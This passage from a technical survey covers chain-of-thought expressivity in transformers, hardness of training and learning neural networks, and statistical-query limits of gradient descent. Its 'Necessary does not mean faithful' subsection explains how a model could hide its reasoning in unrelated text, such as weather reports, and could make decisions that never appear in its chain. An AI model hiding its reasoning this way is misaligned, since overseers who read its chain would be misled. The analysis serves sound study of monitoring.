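Li and colleagues also compared models trained with and without written steps. Written steps give a model more sequential computation, but they also give it more correct labels to learn from in training. To separate these effects, the team trained a third group of models to predict the intermediate results at each position without reading them back. The models trained with written steps did better than this third group at multiplying permutations of five objects, repeated squaring modulo a prime, and evaluating Boolean circuits, and the margin was wide when the models had few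 layers. The team scored the models trained with written steps on whether they predicted every token correctly when given the correct earlier ones, so these models did not have to generate all the steps unaided.

### How few tokens are enough

Proving that a task needs many tokens is harder. For the five cups, the argument about logarithmic chains shows that the number of tokens must grow faster than log n unless TC0 = NC1. Amiri and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, proved unconditionally that parity needs a number of tokens proportional to n when each attention head copies from a single position. That bound does not apply to ordinary attention with O(log n)-bit numbers, which can count the ones in a single pass.

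He and colleagues conjecture that any transformer with O(log n)-bit numbers needs at least on the order of n/log n tokens to multiply n even permutations of five objects. The conjecture is false if the model's vectors may have polynomially many entries. A list of log n permutations has only polynomially many possible values, so a lookup table of polynomial size can multiply the whole list at once. A second table can then multiply the results of log n such lists. One pass therefore handles (log n)² permutations, so n/(log n)² tokens are enough. The conjecture remains plausible for narrow models.

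He and colleagues also trained four-layer models to write only every second running product, every fourth, and so on. These models all did no better than guessing, while models that wrote every product were perfect. Four-layer models can track about 30 permutations in one pass, so they could have multiplied two per token, but training failed to find a way to do it. The result therefore does not show that the task needs n tokens.

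### Padding and repeated layers

Padding tokens, such as a row of dots, also make a model do more computation before it answers, by adding positions on which the layers can work in parallel. Suppose the task is to decide whether any three of n numbers sum to zero. With n³ padding tokens, each token can check one triple, and one more layer can check whether any of them succeeded. But the dots are the same whatever the model has computed, so they carry no results from one pass to the next. The input becomes longer while the depth stays constant, and the computation remains in TC0.

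*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with idealised attention and a polynomial amount of padding can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC0. Padding can thus help with parallel tasks, but these transformers still cannot track five cups unless TC0 = NC1.

Another way to add computation is to repeat the same block of layers before answering, with more repetitions for longer inputs. About log n repetitions are enough for the five cups, because each one can combine results in pairs and so double the number of swaps that a position covers.

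Logarithmically many written tokens cannot do this if TC0 ≠ NC1. The difference arises because a token carries a few bits, while a repetition of the layers passes on the vectors at all n positions. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that repeated layers can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations, and can do strictly more when that number is logarithmic. But each repetition takes more computation than writing a token, because it updates every position instead of computing one new one.

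*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a padded transformer that repeats a fixed block (log n)^d times can still solve only problems in TC^d, which is defined like TC0 but with circuit depth proportional to (log n)^d.

| Resource added to a fixed-depth transformer | Class reached | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC0 | Do any three of n numbers sum to zero? |
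| About log n written tokens | Still inside TC0 | No task known to benefit |
| About n written tokens | At least all regular languages | Tracking five cups |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P | Evaluating any given Boolean circuit |
| About log n repetitions of a block of layers | Inside TC¹ | Tracking five cups |
| The same repetitions plus polynomial padding | Inside TC¹ | Finding a path in a directed graph |

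For the last task, the model can use one padding token for each triple of points in the graph to check whether two known paths join up. Each round then doubles the length of the paths found.

### When a model can do without its chain

The results so far show that some transformer can solve a task with a long enough chain. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He and colleagues instead ask what a trained model could do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any randomised TC0 circuit of a given depth and polynomial size can reach on random inputs from a stated distribution. The depth and the exponent of the polynomial are the same for every input length.

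Any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is such a circuit, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The same holds for models that feed hidden vectors back a constant number of times or refine a whole draft in a constant number of rounds.

He and colleagues call a task inherently serial if no TC0 circuit solves it on every input. This is a worst-case property, and a circuit could still be right almost all the time. A task is average-case serial if its ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed margin, and maximally serial if no such circuit does noticeably better than guessing. The permutation tasks illustrate the range, assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1:

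- For random even permutations of five objects, both the ceiling and the guessing rate are 1/60, so the task is maximally serial.
- For random permutations of all 120 kinds, the ceiling is 1/60 and the guessing rate is 1/120. A circuit can count the odd permutations, which rules out half of the answers.
- If nearly every list of even permutations contains at most three that move anything, the ceiling approaches 1. A circuit can pick out those three and multiply them. The task remains inherently serial because rare inputs are still hard.

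The paper then proves three theorems, which hold however the model was trained. The first, called Necessity, is that accuracy falls to the ceiling or below when the chain is replaced with something a TC0 circuit can produce from the question alone, such as dots, random tokens or the question repeated. This happens because the answer then depends only on the replacement and one final pass.

The Depth theorem shows that no TC0 circuit can closely imitate the chains of a model whose accuracy exceeds the ceiling. The distance between the circuit's distribution of chains and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is right 90% of the time on even permutations, this distance is at least 0.88. The third theorem, Locality, shows that a TC0 circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately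 as the model does, since the model itself uses only one more pass to do this.

All three follow quickly from the TC0 bound on a single pass. The hard part of applying them is finding the ceiling, which is known for few tasks.

In the experiments on even permutations, small models that wrote out every running product were always correct on lists of up to 128 permutations. When He and colleagues replaced these products with irrelevant tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the guessing rate of 1.7%. Models further trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 with their written reasoning and fell to the guessing rate without it.

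This agrees with the theorem, but the same drop occurred on addition modulo 60, where the ceiling is 1. The models had learned to rely on their chains even when the task did not require it. A drop after erasing a chain therefore shows that the model tested needed it, but we can't conclude that every model would without a known ceiling. The Qwen3 models behaved the same way. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered 62% of four-step permutation problems and 60% of four-step problems on addition modulo 60. Replacing the chain with filler reduced both scores to about 1%. He and colleagues report that they had wrongly expected almost no drop on addition, the easier task.

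The paper also reports tests on mathematics problems, where nobody knows the ceiling. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. Shuffling the chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. With only the first half of its AIME chains, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the problems, and 38% of those half-chains already contained the correct answer. Much of the accuracy that remains after these edits may therefore come from copying an answer already stated in the chain. The paper describes these results as exactly what its theorems predict, but no particular accuracy follows from the theorems when the ceiling is unknown.

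### Necessary does not mean faithful

If a model beats the ceiling on a serial task, the Necessity theorem implies that some of the work that produced the answer must have passed through the written tokens. It does not guarantee that someone reading the chain to find out how the model reached its answer could recognise that work.

For example, a model could solve the five-cup problem while writing only about the weather, by using a different weather report for each of the 120 orders. On each pass, the model would translate the last report into an order, apply the next swap and write the report for the new order. The translation needs only a fixed table, so this takes hardly more computation than writing the orders openly. Erasing the text would still destroy the model's accuracy, even though the text never mentioned the cups.

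The guarantee also covers only serial work. A preference for one answer over another, or a decision to ignore an instruction, may take a single pass and never appear in the text, even when the surrounding calculation is correct and written out in full.

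## Why learning a network is hard in the worst case

The constructions so far show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them from examples. Fitting the examples and predicting new labels are separate tasks, and they are hard for different reasons. In the fitting task, we fix an architecture and a finite set of labelled points and look for weights that reproduce the labels. In the prediction task, which is the one the PAC model uses, the learner may output any fast rule that predicts new labels well, whether or not the rule is a network.

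### Fitting three threshold units

Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) concerns a network with n input bits, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that deciding whether any weights fit a given list of labelled inputs is NP-complete.

The proof is a reduction from set splitting. Given a set and some of its subsets, can we divide the set into two sides so that no subset lies wholly on one side? For the elements 1, 2, 3 and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can put 2 on one side and 1 and 3 on the other. The reduction turns such a puzzle into training data:

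- The all-zero input gets the label 1.
- Each element gives an input with a single 1 at its position, labelled 0.
- Each subset gives an input with ones at its members' positions, labelled 1.

Suppose the output unit computes the AND of hidden units A and B. A valid split then gives the weights. Unit A has weight −1 for elements 1 and 3 and weight 3 for element 2, while unit B has weight 3 for elements 1 and 3 and weight −1 for element 2. Both thresholds are −1/2.

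| Input | Label | Sum in A | Sum in B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Conversely, any weights that fit the data give a split. Each single-element input has the label 0, so at least one hidden unit outputs 0 on it, and we put the element on that unit's side. Suppose a whole subset ended up on one unit's side, say A's. Unit A outputs 1 on the all-zero input, so its threshold is negative. It outputs 0 on each member alone, so each member's weight is at or below that threshold. Because the threshold is negative, the sum of these weights is also at or below it, so A outputs 0 on the subset's own input, which contradicts that input's label of 1. If we add the subset {1, 3} to the example, no split exists, so no weights fit.

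The output unit could also compute a function other than AND, so Blum and Rivest add three input bits and six labelled points that rule this out.

The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that if P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some training sets. Stephen Judd had shown in 1987 that even getting two thirds of the labels right is NP-hard, but his networks were irregular and grew with the input. Blum and Rivest's network is about as simple as a network with a hidden layer can be.

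A variant of the same network shows that hardness of fitting need not carry over to prediction. If the output unit computes the exclusive OR of A and B, fitting is again NP-complete, at least when inputs can take three values. The exclusive OR is 1 when one unit's sum is above its threshold and the other's is below. Ties aside, this happens when the product of the two differences between sum and threshold is negative. Multiplied out, that product is a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of pairs of inputs. Linear programming can find suitable weights for such a sum in polynomial time, which gives a rule that fits the data but is not a three-unit network.

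NP-hardness of fitting therefore restricts only "proper" learners, which must output a network of the prescribed shape. It restricts them because, when the data are drawn uniformly from n given points, a proper learner with error below 1/n must fit all n points.

### ReLU networks with few inputs

Fitting remains hard when ReLU units replace thresholds. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best fit is NP-hard even for networks with no hidden units. If a single ReLU can fit the data exactly, linear programming finds the weights, because each positive label gives an equation and each zero label an inequality. If no exact fit exists, the best fit depends on which points should fall on the flat side of the ReLU, and the number of ways to choose them grows exponentially with the input dimension.

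Low dimension removes this source of hardness. DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions*, observed that fitting a fixed architecture takes polynomial time if the input dimension is constant. In d dimensions, a hyperplane can divide n points in only about n^d ways. An algorithm by Arora and colleagues tries every division for each of k hidden ReLUs and solves an easy convex problem for each combination. There are about 2^k × n^(dk) combinations. With two inputs and 1,000 points, this is about 4 × 10^12 for two hidden units and about 10^63 for ten.

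No method can avoid this kind of growth in the number of units unless P = NP. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that fitting is NP-hard with only two inputs if the number of hidden ReLUs can grow. Their proof builds ridges across the plane from four ReLUs each:

ReLU(t + 2) − ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2), where t = x₂ − s·x₁.

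This function is 1 along a stripe of slope s and falls to 0 on both sides. The data points are placed so that only finitely many slopes fit, and each stripe's slope encodes one choice in a satisfiability problem. An exact fit exists only if the formula has a suitable assignment. Since even telling zero error from positive error is hard, no fast method can guarantee an error within any fixed factor of the best possible one. The proof leaves open how hard it is to get within a small additive error.

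Froese and Hertrich also show that the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to the input dimension, even for four hidden ReLUs. Unlike the NP-hardness result, this bound depends on the exponential time hypothesis, which is now in dispute. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the minimum number of hidden units is also NP-hard in every fixed input dimension, including one.

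### Fitting can be harder than NP

The obvious certificate for a yes-answer to the fitting problem is the list of weights, but for some networks these weights may be impossible to write down briefly. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether given polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients have a solution in real numbers. The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces to this problem in polynomial time, and a problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

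∃ℝ contains NP, because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces a real variable to be 0 or 1. It lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Most theorists believe all three classes differ, but no one has proved it. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) illustrate the difficulty of ∃ℝ problems by asking how small a square can be and still hold eleven unit squares without overlap. A short formula can express this question, but mathematicians know only that the smallest possible side length is between about 3.79 and 3.88.

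Polynomials arise in training because weights on successive layers multiply. If an input of 1 passes through a linear unit with incoming weight u and outgoing weight v, the output is uv. Fitting a target output of 1 then requires uv = 1. Abrahamsen and colleagues combined such constraints with additions to encode arbitrary polynomial systems, proving that fitting is ∃ℝ-complete. But they also chose which connections the network has, and their instances would be easy if the network were fully connected.

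*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed this limitation. Its result holds for fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. With one output, the problem is in NP. If v is positive, v·ReLU(ux + b) equals ReLU(vux + vb), so we can absorb the size of each outgoing weight into the incoming weights and bias. Given a certificate listing which points activate which units, the remaining conditions for an exact fit are linear. With two outputs, each hidden unit has two outgoing weights, and rescaling can absorb the size of only one of them.

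Bertschinger and colleagues also show that some whole-number data sets have an exact fit only with irrational weights. A network can fit one such data set exactly with weights of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, but not with fractions alone. Rounding the weights to any number of decimal places would ruin the exact fit. For activation functions such as the sigmoid, which involves an exponential, *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) notes that the problem might be undecidable.

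Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why people train networks with gradient methods instead of the solvers that work well for many NP-complete problems. This explanation is not very convincing, because the theorem concerns exact arithmetic and an exact threshold, while practitioners store weights in 32 bits or fewer and accept a small error. Abrahamsen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Nobody has shown that approximate fitting is ∃ℝ-hard, but Bertschinger and colleagues also know of no proof that it is in NP.

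### More units than data points

All of these hardness results require more data points than a network of the given size can always fit. If the network has at least as many hidden units as there are data points, and no input appears with two different labels, an exact fit exists and is easy to find.

Project the points onto a random direction, so that distinct points almost certainly land at distinct positions. Then draw a zigzag line through the labels. For the labels 1, 0 and 4 at positions t = 0, 1 and 3, the network is

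1 − ReLU(t) + 3ReLU(t − 1).

At t = 3 this gives 1 − 3 + 6 = 4. Each unit bends the line at one data point and changes nothing to its left, so we can set the units one after another. With a constant at the output, n points need at most n − 1 units. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) shows that fitting two ReLUs is NP-hard, but that a randomised algorithm can fit N ReLUs to N points in polynomial time.

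The boundary is fairly sharp, since the number of points in Bertschinger and colleagues' hard instances is only a constant multiple of the number of hidden units. Extra units do not solve the prediction task, however, because the zigzag fits random labels as easily as meaningful ones. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the network will predict anything.

### A learner that would break a cipher

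A proof that prediction is hard must hold whatever prediction rule the learner outputs, so it cannot rely on requiring the learner to output a network of a particular shape. The standard argument uses a family of pseudorandom functions f_s, which can be computed quickly with the secret key s but look like truly random functions to anyone without it.

1. A small Boolean circuit computes f_s. Replacing its gates with ReLU formulas gives a small network with the key built into its weights.
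2. Suppose that some fast learner can reach 60% accuracy on every network of that size, given polynomially many random examples.
3. Take an unknown function with outputs 0 and 1. Give the learner random inputs with their labels, then test its rule on 1,000 fresh inputs.
4. If the function is f_s, the rule is right about 60% of the time. If the function is truly random, the labels of fresh inputs are coin flips unrelated to anything the learner has seen, so the rule is right about 50% of the time.
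5. A cutoff at 55% lies about three standard errors from both values. The test therefore gives the wrong answer less than once in a thousand runs, apart from the learner's own small chance of failure, and the function was not pseudorandom after all.

The argument works for any accuracy that exceeds chance by 1/n^c for some constant c, if the test uses more inputs. It also works for any output rule that runs in polynomial time. More data would not help the learner. With a 128-bit key, about 200 examples usually leave only one candidate key, but finding it by trying every possible key would take up to 2^128 attempts.

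The key is random, so the learner fails on average over the networks in the family. The family is highly artificial. No learner can have a worst-case guarantee for all small networks, but the argument doesn't show whether the functions people usually train networks to compute are hard to learn.

### Shallower networks and milder data

In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key encryption to prove hardness of this kind for constant-depth networks of threshold units. Anyone with the public key can generate unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random bits, with the encrypted message as the input and the bit as the label. A learner that predicts the bits can decrypt messages. The proof relies on standard assumptions in number theory, such as the security of the RSA cryptosystem or the hardness of factoring.

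Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov later proved this for networks with only one hidden layer, using a lattice-based encryption scheme with simpler decryption. They assume that finding approximately shortest vectors in certain lattices is hard. Their result allows an unrestricted input distribution, for example one on strings of bits, as Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) note in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Researchers then asked whether learning becomes easy for smoother data. The usual test case is Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent normal variables.

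In 2021, Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi found a way to extend hardness results from bit-string inputs to Gaussian inputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. It starts with a random string of bits x and a label y = f(x), where f is hard to learn. It then replaces each bit with the absolute value of a normal variable, keeping the value positive if the bit is 1 and making it negative if the bit is 0. The resulting vector z is exactly Gaussian, and its signs encode x.

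The difficulty is that a ReLU network computes a continuous function and cannot read signs perfectly. It can use a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between −δ and δ, but this gives a wrong value near zero. Daniely and Vardi therefore add a bump function that is 1 within δ of zero and 0 beyond 2δ. The network's output is

ReLU(f(ramp(z)) − total of the bumps).

If any coordinate falls within δ of zero, the output is 0. Everywhere else, the ramp recovers the bits correctly, so the output equals ReLU(y − sum of the bumps). Since one can compute this label from y and z without knowing f, every example about bits can be turned into a correct, noise-free example for a learner that expects Gaussian inputs. With 100 coordinates and δ = 1/10,000, the bumps affect only about 1.6% of inputs, so a good rule for the new problem also predicts f.

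Daniely and Vardi start from functions with one hidden layer and end with three, because the ramp and the outer ReLU each add one. They assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. These functions stretch a short random string into a polynomially longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

Chen and colleagues reduced the number of hidden layers needed for the hardness result from three to two. They start from functions that depend on the input only through a whole-number sum with polynomially many possible values. One layer can then both look up the label for that sum and suppress the output near ambiguous inputs. They assume that Learning with Rounding is hard. In this problem, the secret is a list of whole numbers used to weight the input, and each label is the remainder of the weighted sum, rounded. With the secret (37,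 52) and the input (4, 9), the sum is 616, the remainder modulo 100 is 16, and rounding to the nearest ten gives 20. The learner could recover the secret by solving linear equations if the labels weren't rounded, but no known fast method can tell the rounded labels from random ones when the list is long.

The constructed network is slightly larger than polynomial in the length of the secret, so the assumption must also rule out algorithms that take slightly more than polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound without cryptographic assumptions, but it applies only to statistical-query methods.

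Li, Zadik and Zampetakis proved that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn from Gaussian inputs when the labels contain a small amount of Gaussian noise. The functions to be learned are waves that rise and fall along one secret direction. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) had studied such waves, but its hardness result for polynomially small noise assumed an adversary could choose the noise. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis hide the adversary's noise by adding Gaussian noise.

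A network with one hidden layer can reproduce the wave over the range where nearly all inputs fall. In 10,000 dimensions, a hard wave has about 200 periods per unit of length, and all but about one input in 16,000 lie within 4 units of the centre along the secret direction. The wave has about 1,600 periods over that 8-unit range, with two bends each, so reproducing it takes about 3,200 hidden units, one per bend. In d dimensions, the width has to grow slightly faster than √(d log d).

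| Result | Hidden layers | Inputs | Noise in labels | What must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | Some constant | Encrypted messages | None | Breaking RSA or factoring |
| Klivans and Sherstov | 1 | Encrypted messages | None | Approximating shortest lattice vectors |
| Daniely and Vardi | 3 | Gaussian | None | Detecting the output of a local pseudorandom generator |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Gaussian | None | Learning with Rounding |
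| Li, Zadik and Zampetakis | 1 | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | Estimating shortest lattice vectors, even on a quantum computer |

The lattice problems in the last two rows are unstructured, unlike those in which Anthropic's recent quantum algorithm lowered the company's confidence.

### Where efficient algorithms exist

With Gaussian inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a single unit. It can also learn one hidden layer if the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A simple average shows why independence helps. For ReLUs without added constants, multiplying each label by x_i·x_j (or by x_i·x_j − 1 if i = j) and averaging over the data gives entry i, j of a matrix. This matrix is a sum of terms, one for each hidden unit, built from that unit's weight vector. If the vectors are independent, the terms cannot cancel, so the matrix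 determines the space the vectors span.

When the units' weight vectors are linearly dependent, their contributions can cancel. In the plane, for example, suppose two units have output weight +1 and weight vectors along the axes, and two have output weight −1 and weight vectors along the diagonals. Their contributions add up to exactly zero, so an algorithm needs more complicated averages.

Networks with few units are also easier to learn. If the first layer has k hidden units, the output depends on the input only through k directions. Once an algorithm has found these directions, it can search a k-dimensional space, whatever the input dimension. Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm for ReLU networks of any depth without added constants. Its running time is polynomial in the input dimension but can grow very fast with the size of the network and the accuracy required. This algorithm doesn't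 contradict the hardness theorems, because the networks in those theorems use added constants and grow with the input dimension.

Learning also becomes easier when the learner can choose the inputs. An efficient algorithm can reconstruct any network with one hidden layer if it can query the network's output at any input. Chen and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for all networks beyond some constant depth, because constant-depth networks can compute pseudorandom functions, which stay secure even when an attacker chooses the inputs.

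The remaining gap is the case of one hidden layer with polynomially many units, Gaussian inputs and no noise. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis point out that lattice methods succeed for related periodic functions when the noise is exponentially small. These methods would be of little use on real data, which always contains some noise.

### From the worst case to practice

Worst-case hardness often doesn't predict how hard typical instances are. Deciding how many guards are needed to watch every point of an art gallery is also ∃ℝ-complete, yet Bertschinger and colleagues note that specialised heuristics solve it well. The hardness theorems imply that any proof that training a network succeeds must use some property of the data or target that encrypted functions lack, and nobody has described that property satisfactorily.

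One possible explanation was the shape of the loss, the error as a function of the weights. If every local minimum is global, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a bad one. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not enough for efficient learning. It studies tree tensor networks, a simplified model that combines its inputs in a tree of multilinear maps. These networks can represent parity functions, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. Yet for every target that the model can represent, each local minimum with the smallest possible weights is global.

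The obstacle to learning parity is a flat region of the loss around a half-learned solution. Near an ordinary saddle point, moving a distance r in the right direction lowers the loss by roughly r². For parity on n bits, it lowers the loss by at most on the order of r^(n/2). With 40 bits and r = 0.1, that is 10^−20 instead of 10^−2. It is not known whether ordinary ReLU networks behave the same way, but the absence of bad local minima can't by itself explain why training works on ordinary data.

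A search system stores each document as a vector, and a trained encoder turns each query into a vector that should lie close to the relevant documents. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ask whether encoders can learn to produce good query vectors when such vectors exist. On nearly all of 20 data sets, there are query vectors that retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents, but trained encoders rarely retrieved more than 50% on new queries. They also construct a task that a small network with one hidden layer solves perfectly, although learners that use statistical queries need exponentially many of them to do better than guessing.

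The theorem does not show that computational hardness causes the gap on real data. The 95% figure comes from optimising each query's vector using the known correct documents, so there may be no compact rule that produces these vectors from the text. The choice of model also matters. On one synthetic data set, a fine-tuned encoder with 4 billion parameters retrieved all the relevant documents for its training queries but only 6.8% for new ones. A model that stores several vectors per text and can match individual words retrieved 99.8%.

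## What gradient descent can and cannot learn

In practice, people train networks with gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates these effects at each step from a few random examples, called a batch. The cryptographic results in the previous section apply to every efficient learner, but gradient descent can also fail on problems that other algorithms solve easily.

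### Statistical queries

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model to study learners that never see individual examples. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane (2026) use in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning*, the learner submits a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives a number within a tolerance τ of the average of q over the distribution. This can be any number in that range, including the one least helpful to the learner. For instance, the learner can submit y·x₃ to estimate how strongly the label correlates with the third coordinate of the input.

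About 1/τ² random examples are enough to answer a query with tolerance τ, so an efficient learner may ask polynomially many queries, each with a tolerance of at least one over a polynomial.

Gradient descent fits this model because the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients for single examples. Each weight's part of the gradient, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, is therefore the answer to one query. The tolerance represents rounding error or the error from averaging over a batch. Training a million weights for a thousand steps uses a billion queries.

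The statistical-query dimension measures how hard a class of functions is for such learners. In one common version, it is the largest D for which the class contains D functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/D. Each query can correlate noticeably with only about 1/τ² of these functions, so an unhelpful answer rules out about that many candidates. The learner therefore needs on the order of Dτ² queries.

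### The parity barrier

Parities have the largest possible dimension. If we write each bit as +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, the parity χ_S(x) of a set S of positions is the product of the bits at those positions. Different parities are uncorrelated on uniformly random inputs, so all 2^n of them count towards the dimension.

We can see the effect on the gradient directly. Let f(x) be the network's output, g(x) its derivative with respect to one weight, and ½(f(x) − χ_S(x))² the loss. The gradient for that weight is

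average of f(x)g(x) − average of χ_S(x)g(x).

Only the second term depends on the target. The parities are uncorrelated, so they act like perpendicular axes in the space of functions on n bits, and the average of χ_S(x)g(x) is the coordinate of g along the axis χ_S. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of all 2^n coordinates add up to the average of g². For example, if g is a function of two bits that equals 1 when both are +1 and 0 otherwise, its coordinate along each of the four parities is 1/4. The squares of these coordinates add up to 1/4, which is also the average of g².

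If S is random, the gradient's variance is therefore at most the average of g² divided by 2^n. With n = 50 and g of size about 1, the gradient typically varies by about 3 × 10^−8 from one target to another. Rounding a number near 1 in 32-bit arithmetic can change it by twice that, 6 × 10^−8. Measuring a difference this small by averaging would take about 10^15 examples, although a little over 50 examples usually determine the parity.

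To see why training fails, suppose a network has a million weights and trains for a million steps on 100-bit inputs, with a tolerance of 10^−7. For any one query, the share of parities that change the answer by more than the tolerance is at most 1/(2^100 × 10^−14), or about 8 × 10^−17. Over all 10^12 queries, the total is fewer than one parity in 10,000. For all the other parities, answers that ignore the target are valid throughout training, so the learner ends with the same network whichever of them is the target. That network does no better than guessing on a typical parity.

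This average-case result over parities on uniformly random inputs holds for all architectures and initial weights. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves a general version, in which the gradient's sensitivity to the target falls in proportion to the number of uncorrelated targets. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) applies the argument to classes that are almost pairwise independent, meaning roughly that a random target's labels on two different inputs are almost independent.

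The barrier also depends on the input distribution. Suppose that each bit is +1 with probability 3/4 and the target is the product of three bits. The target's correlation with each of these three bits is 1/4, and its correlation with any other bit is 1/16, so a learner can find the three bits by measuring one correlation at a time.

### An algorithm that learns parity

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, learns parity without difficulty if the labels contain no errors. Go back to bits written as 0 and 1, and let s₁, s₂ and s₃ record whether each of three positions belongs to the hidden set. Three examples give three equations, in which only odd or even matters:

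| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | s₁ + s₃ is odd |
| 110 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ is odd |
| 111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even |

The last two equations give s₃ = 1, the first then gives s₁ = 0, and the second gives s₂ = 1, so the hidden set is positions 2 and 3. The method takes polynomial time, so the parity barrier applies to statistical-query learners, not to learning in general.

Gaussian elimination uses each example exactly, which a statistical-query learner cannot do, so a few wrong labels can spoil its solution. Learning parities from noisy labels is conjectured to be hard even for general algorithms, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture.

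### Batch size and precision

Real SGD uses small batches, so its updates depend on individual examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD with one example per step can match any efficient learning algorithm, if the network it trains is designed for the purpose.

The gradient for one example depends on that example alone, so a suitable network can copy the example into its weights. Other parts of the network then run the chosen algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, using the weights as memory. The initial weights do not depend on the target, and the construction tolerates a little noise. Nobody would build such a network in practice, since one could run the algorithm directly. But because such a network exists, any proof of a limit specific to SGD must also restrict the network or the way SGD runs.

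Abbe and Sandon also proved that large batches remove this power. Their bound uses cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently from the class. If C is the cross-predictability, m the batch size and σ the amount of noise in the gradient, the error is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4),

where J is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. With polynomial training time, J/σ is at most polynomial. For parities C is 2^−n, so very large batches keep the error close to 1/2. With m = 1 the bracket is at least 1, so the bound no longer forces the learner to guess.

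Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, located the change more precisely. They clip every gradient to lie between −1 and 1 and round it to roughly the nearest multiple of a precision ρ. With batch size b:

- If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can do whatever any efficient learner can do from random examples.
- If bρ² exceeds a constant times log n, SGD with polynomially many weights and steps can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

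At a precision of 2^−8, batches of up to 31 examples meet the first condition, while batches must be larger than a constant times 65,536 log n to meet the second. At a precision of 2^−24, batches of up to about two million examples meet the first condition. The power of SGD is unknown for batch sizes between the two conditions.

The proof recovers a complete example from averages over batches. If the error is below 1/(2b), rounding an average to the nearest multiple of 1/b gives the exact number of examples in the batch with some property. The procedure builds up a string of bits, starting from the empty string:

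1. Draw a new batch and count the examples that begin with the current string. Also count, for each later position, how many of these have a one there.
2. If no example matches, draw another batch.
3. If exactly one matches, the counts at the later positions are its bits, so the whole example is known.
4. If several match, add a 0 or a 1 to the string, with probabilities proportional to how many matching examples continue each way, and repeat.

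The procedure needs a number of batches proportional to n to recover each example, and the recovered examples follow the original distribution. With full-batch training on m examples, a precision finer than 1/(8m) has the same effect.

In principle, SGD could therefore learn parity at common settings of 32-bit numbers and batches of a few thousand. Ordinary networks still fail to learn large parities in experiments. The statistical-query theorem alone cannot explain this, because it does not apply at that batch size and precision.

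### Sparse parities and hidden progress

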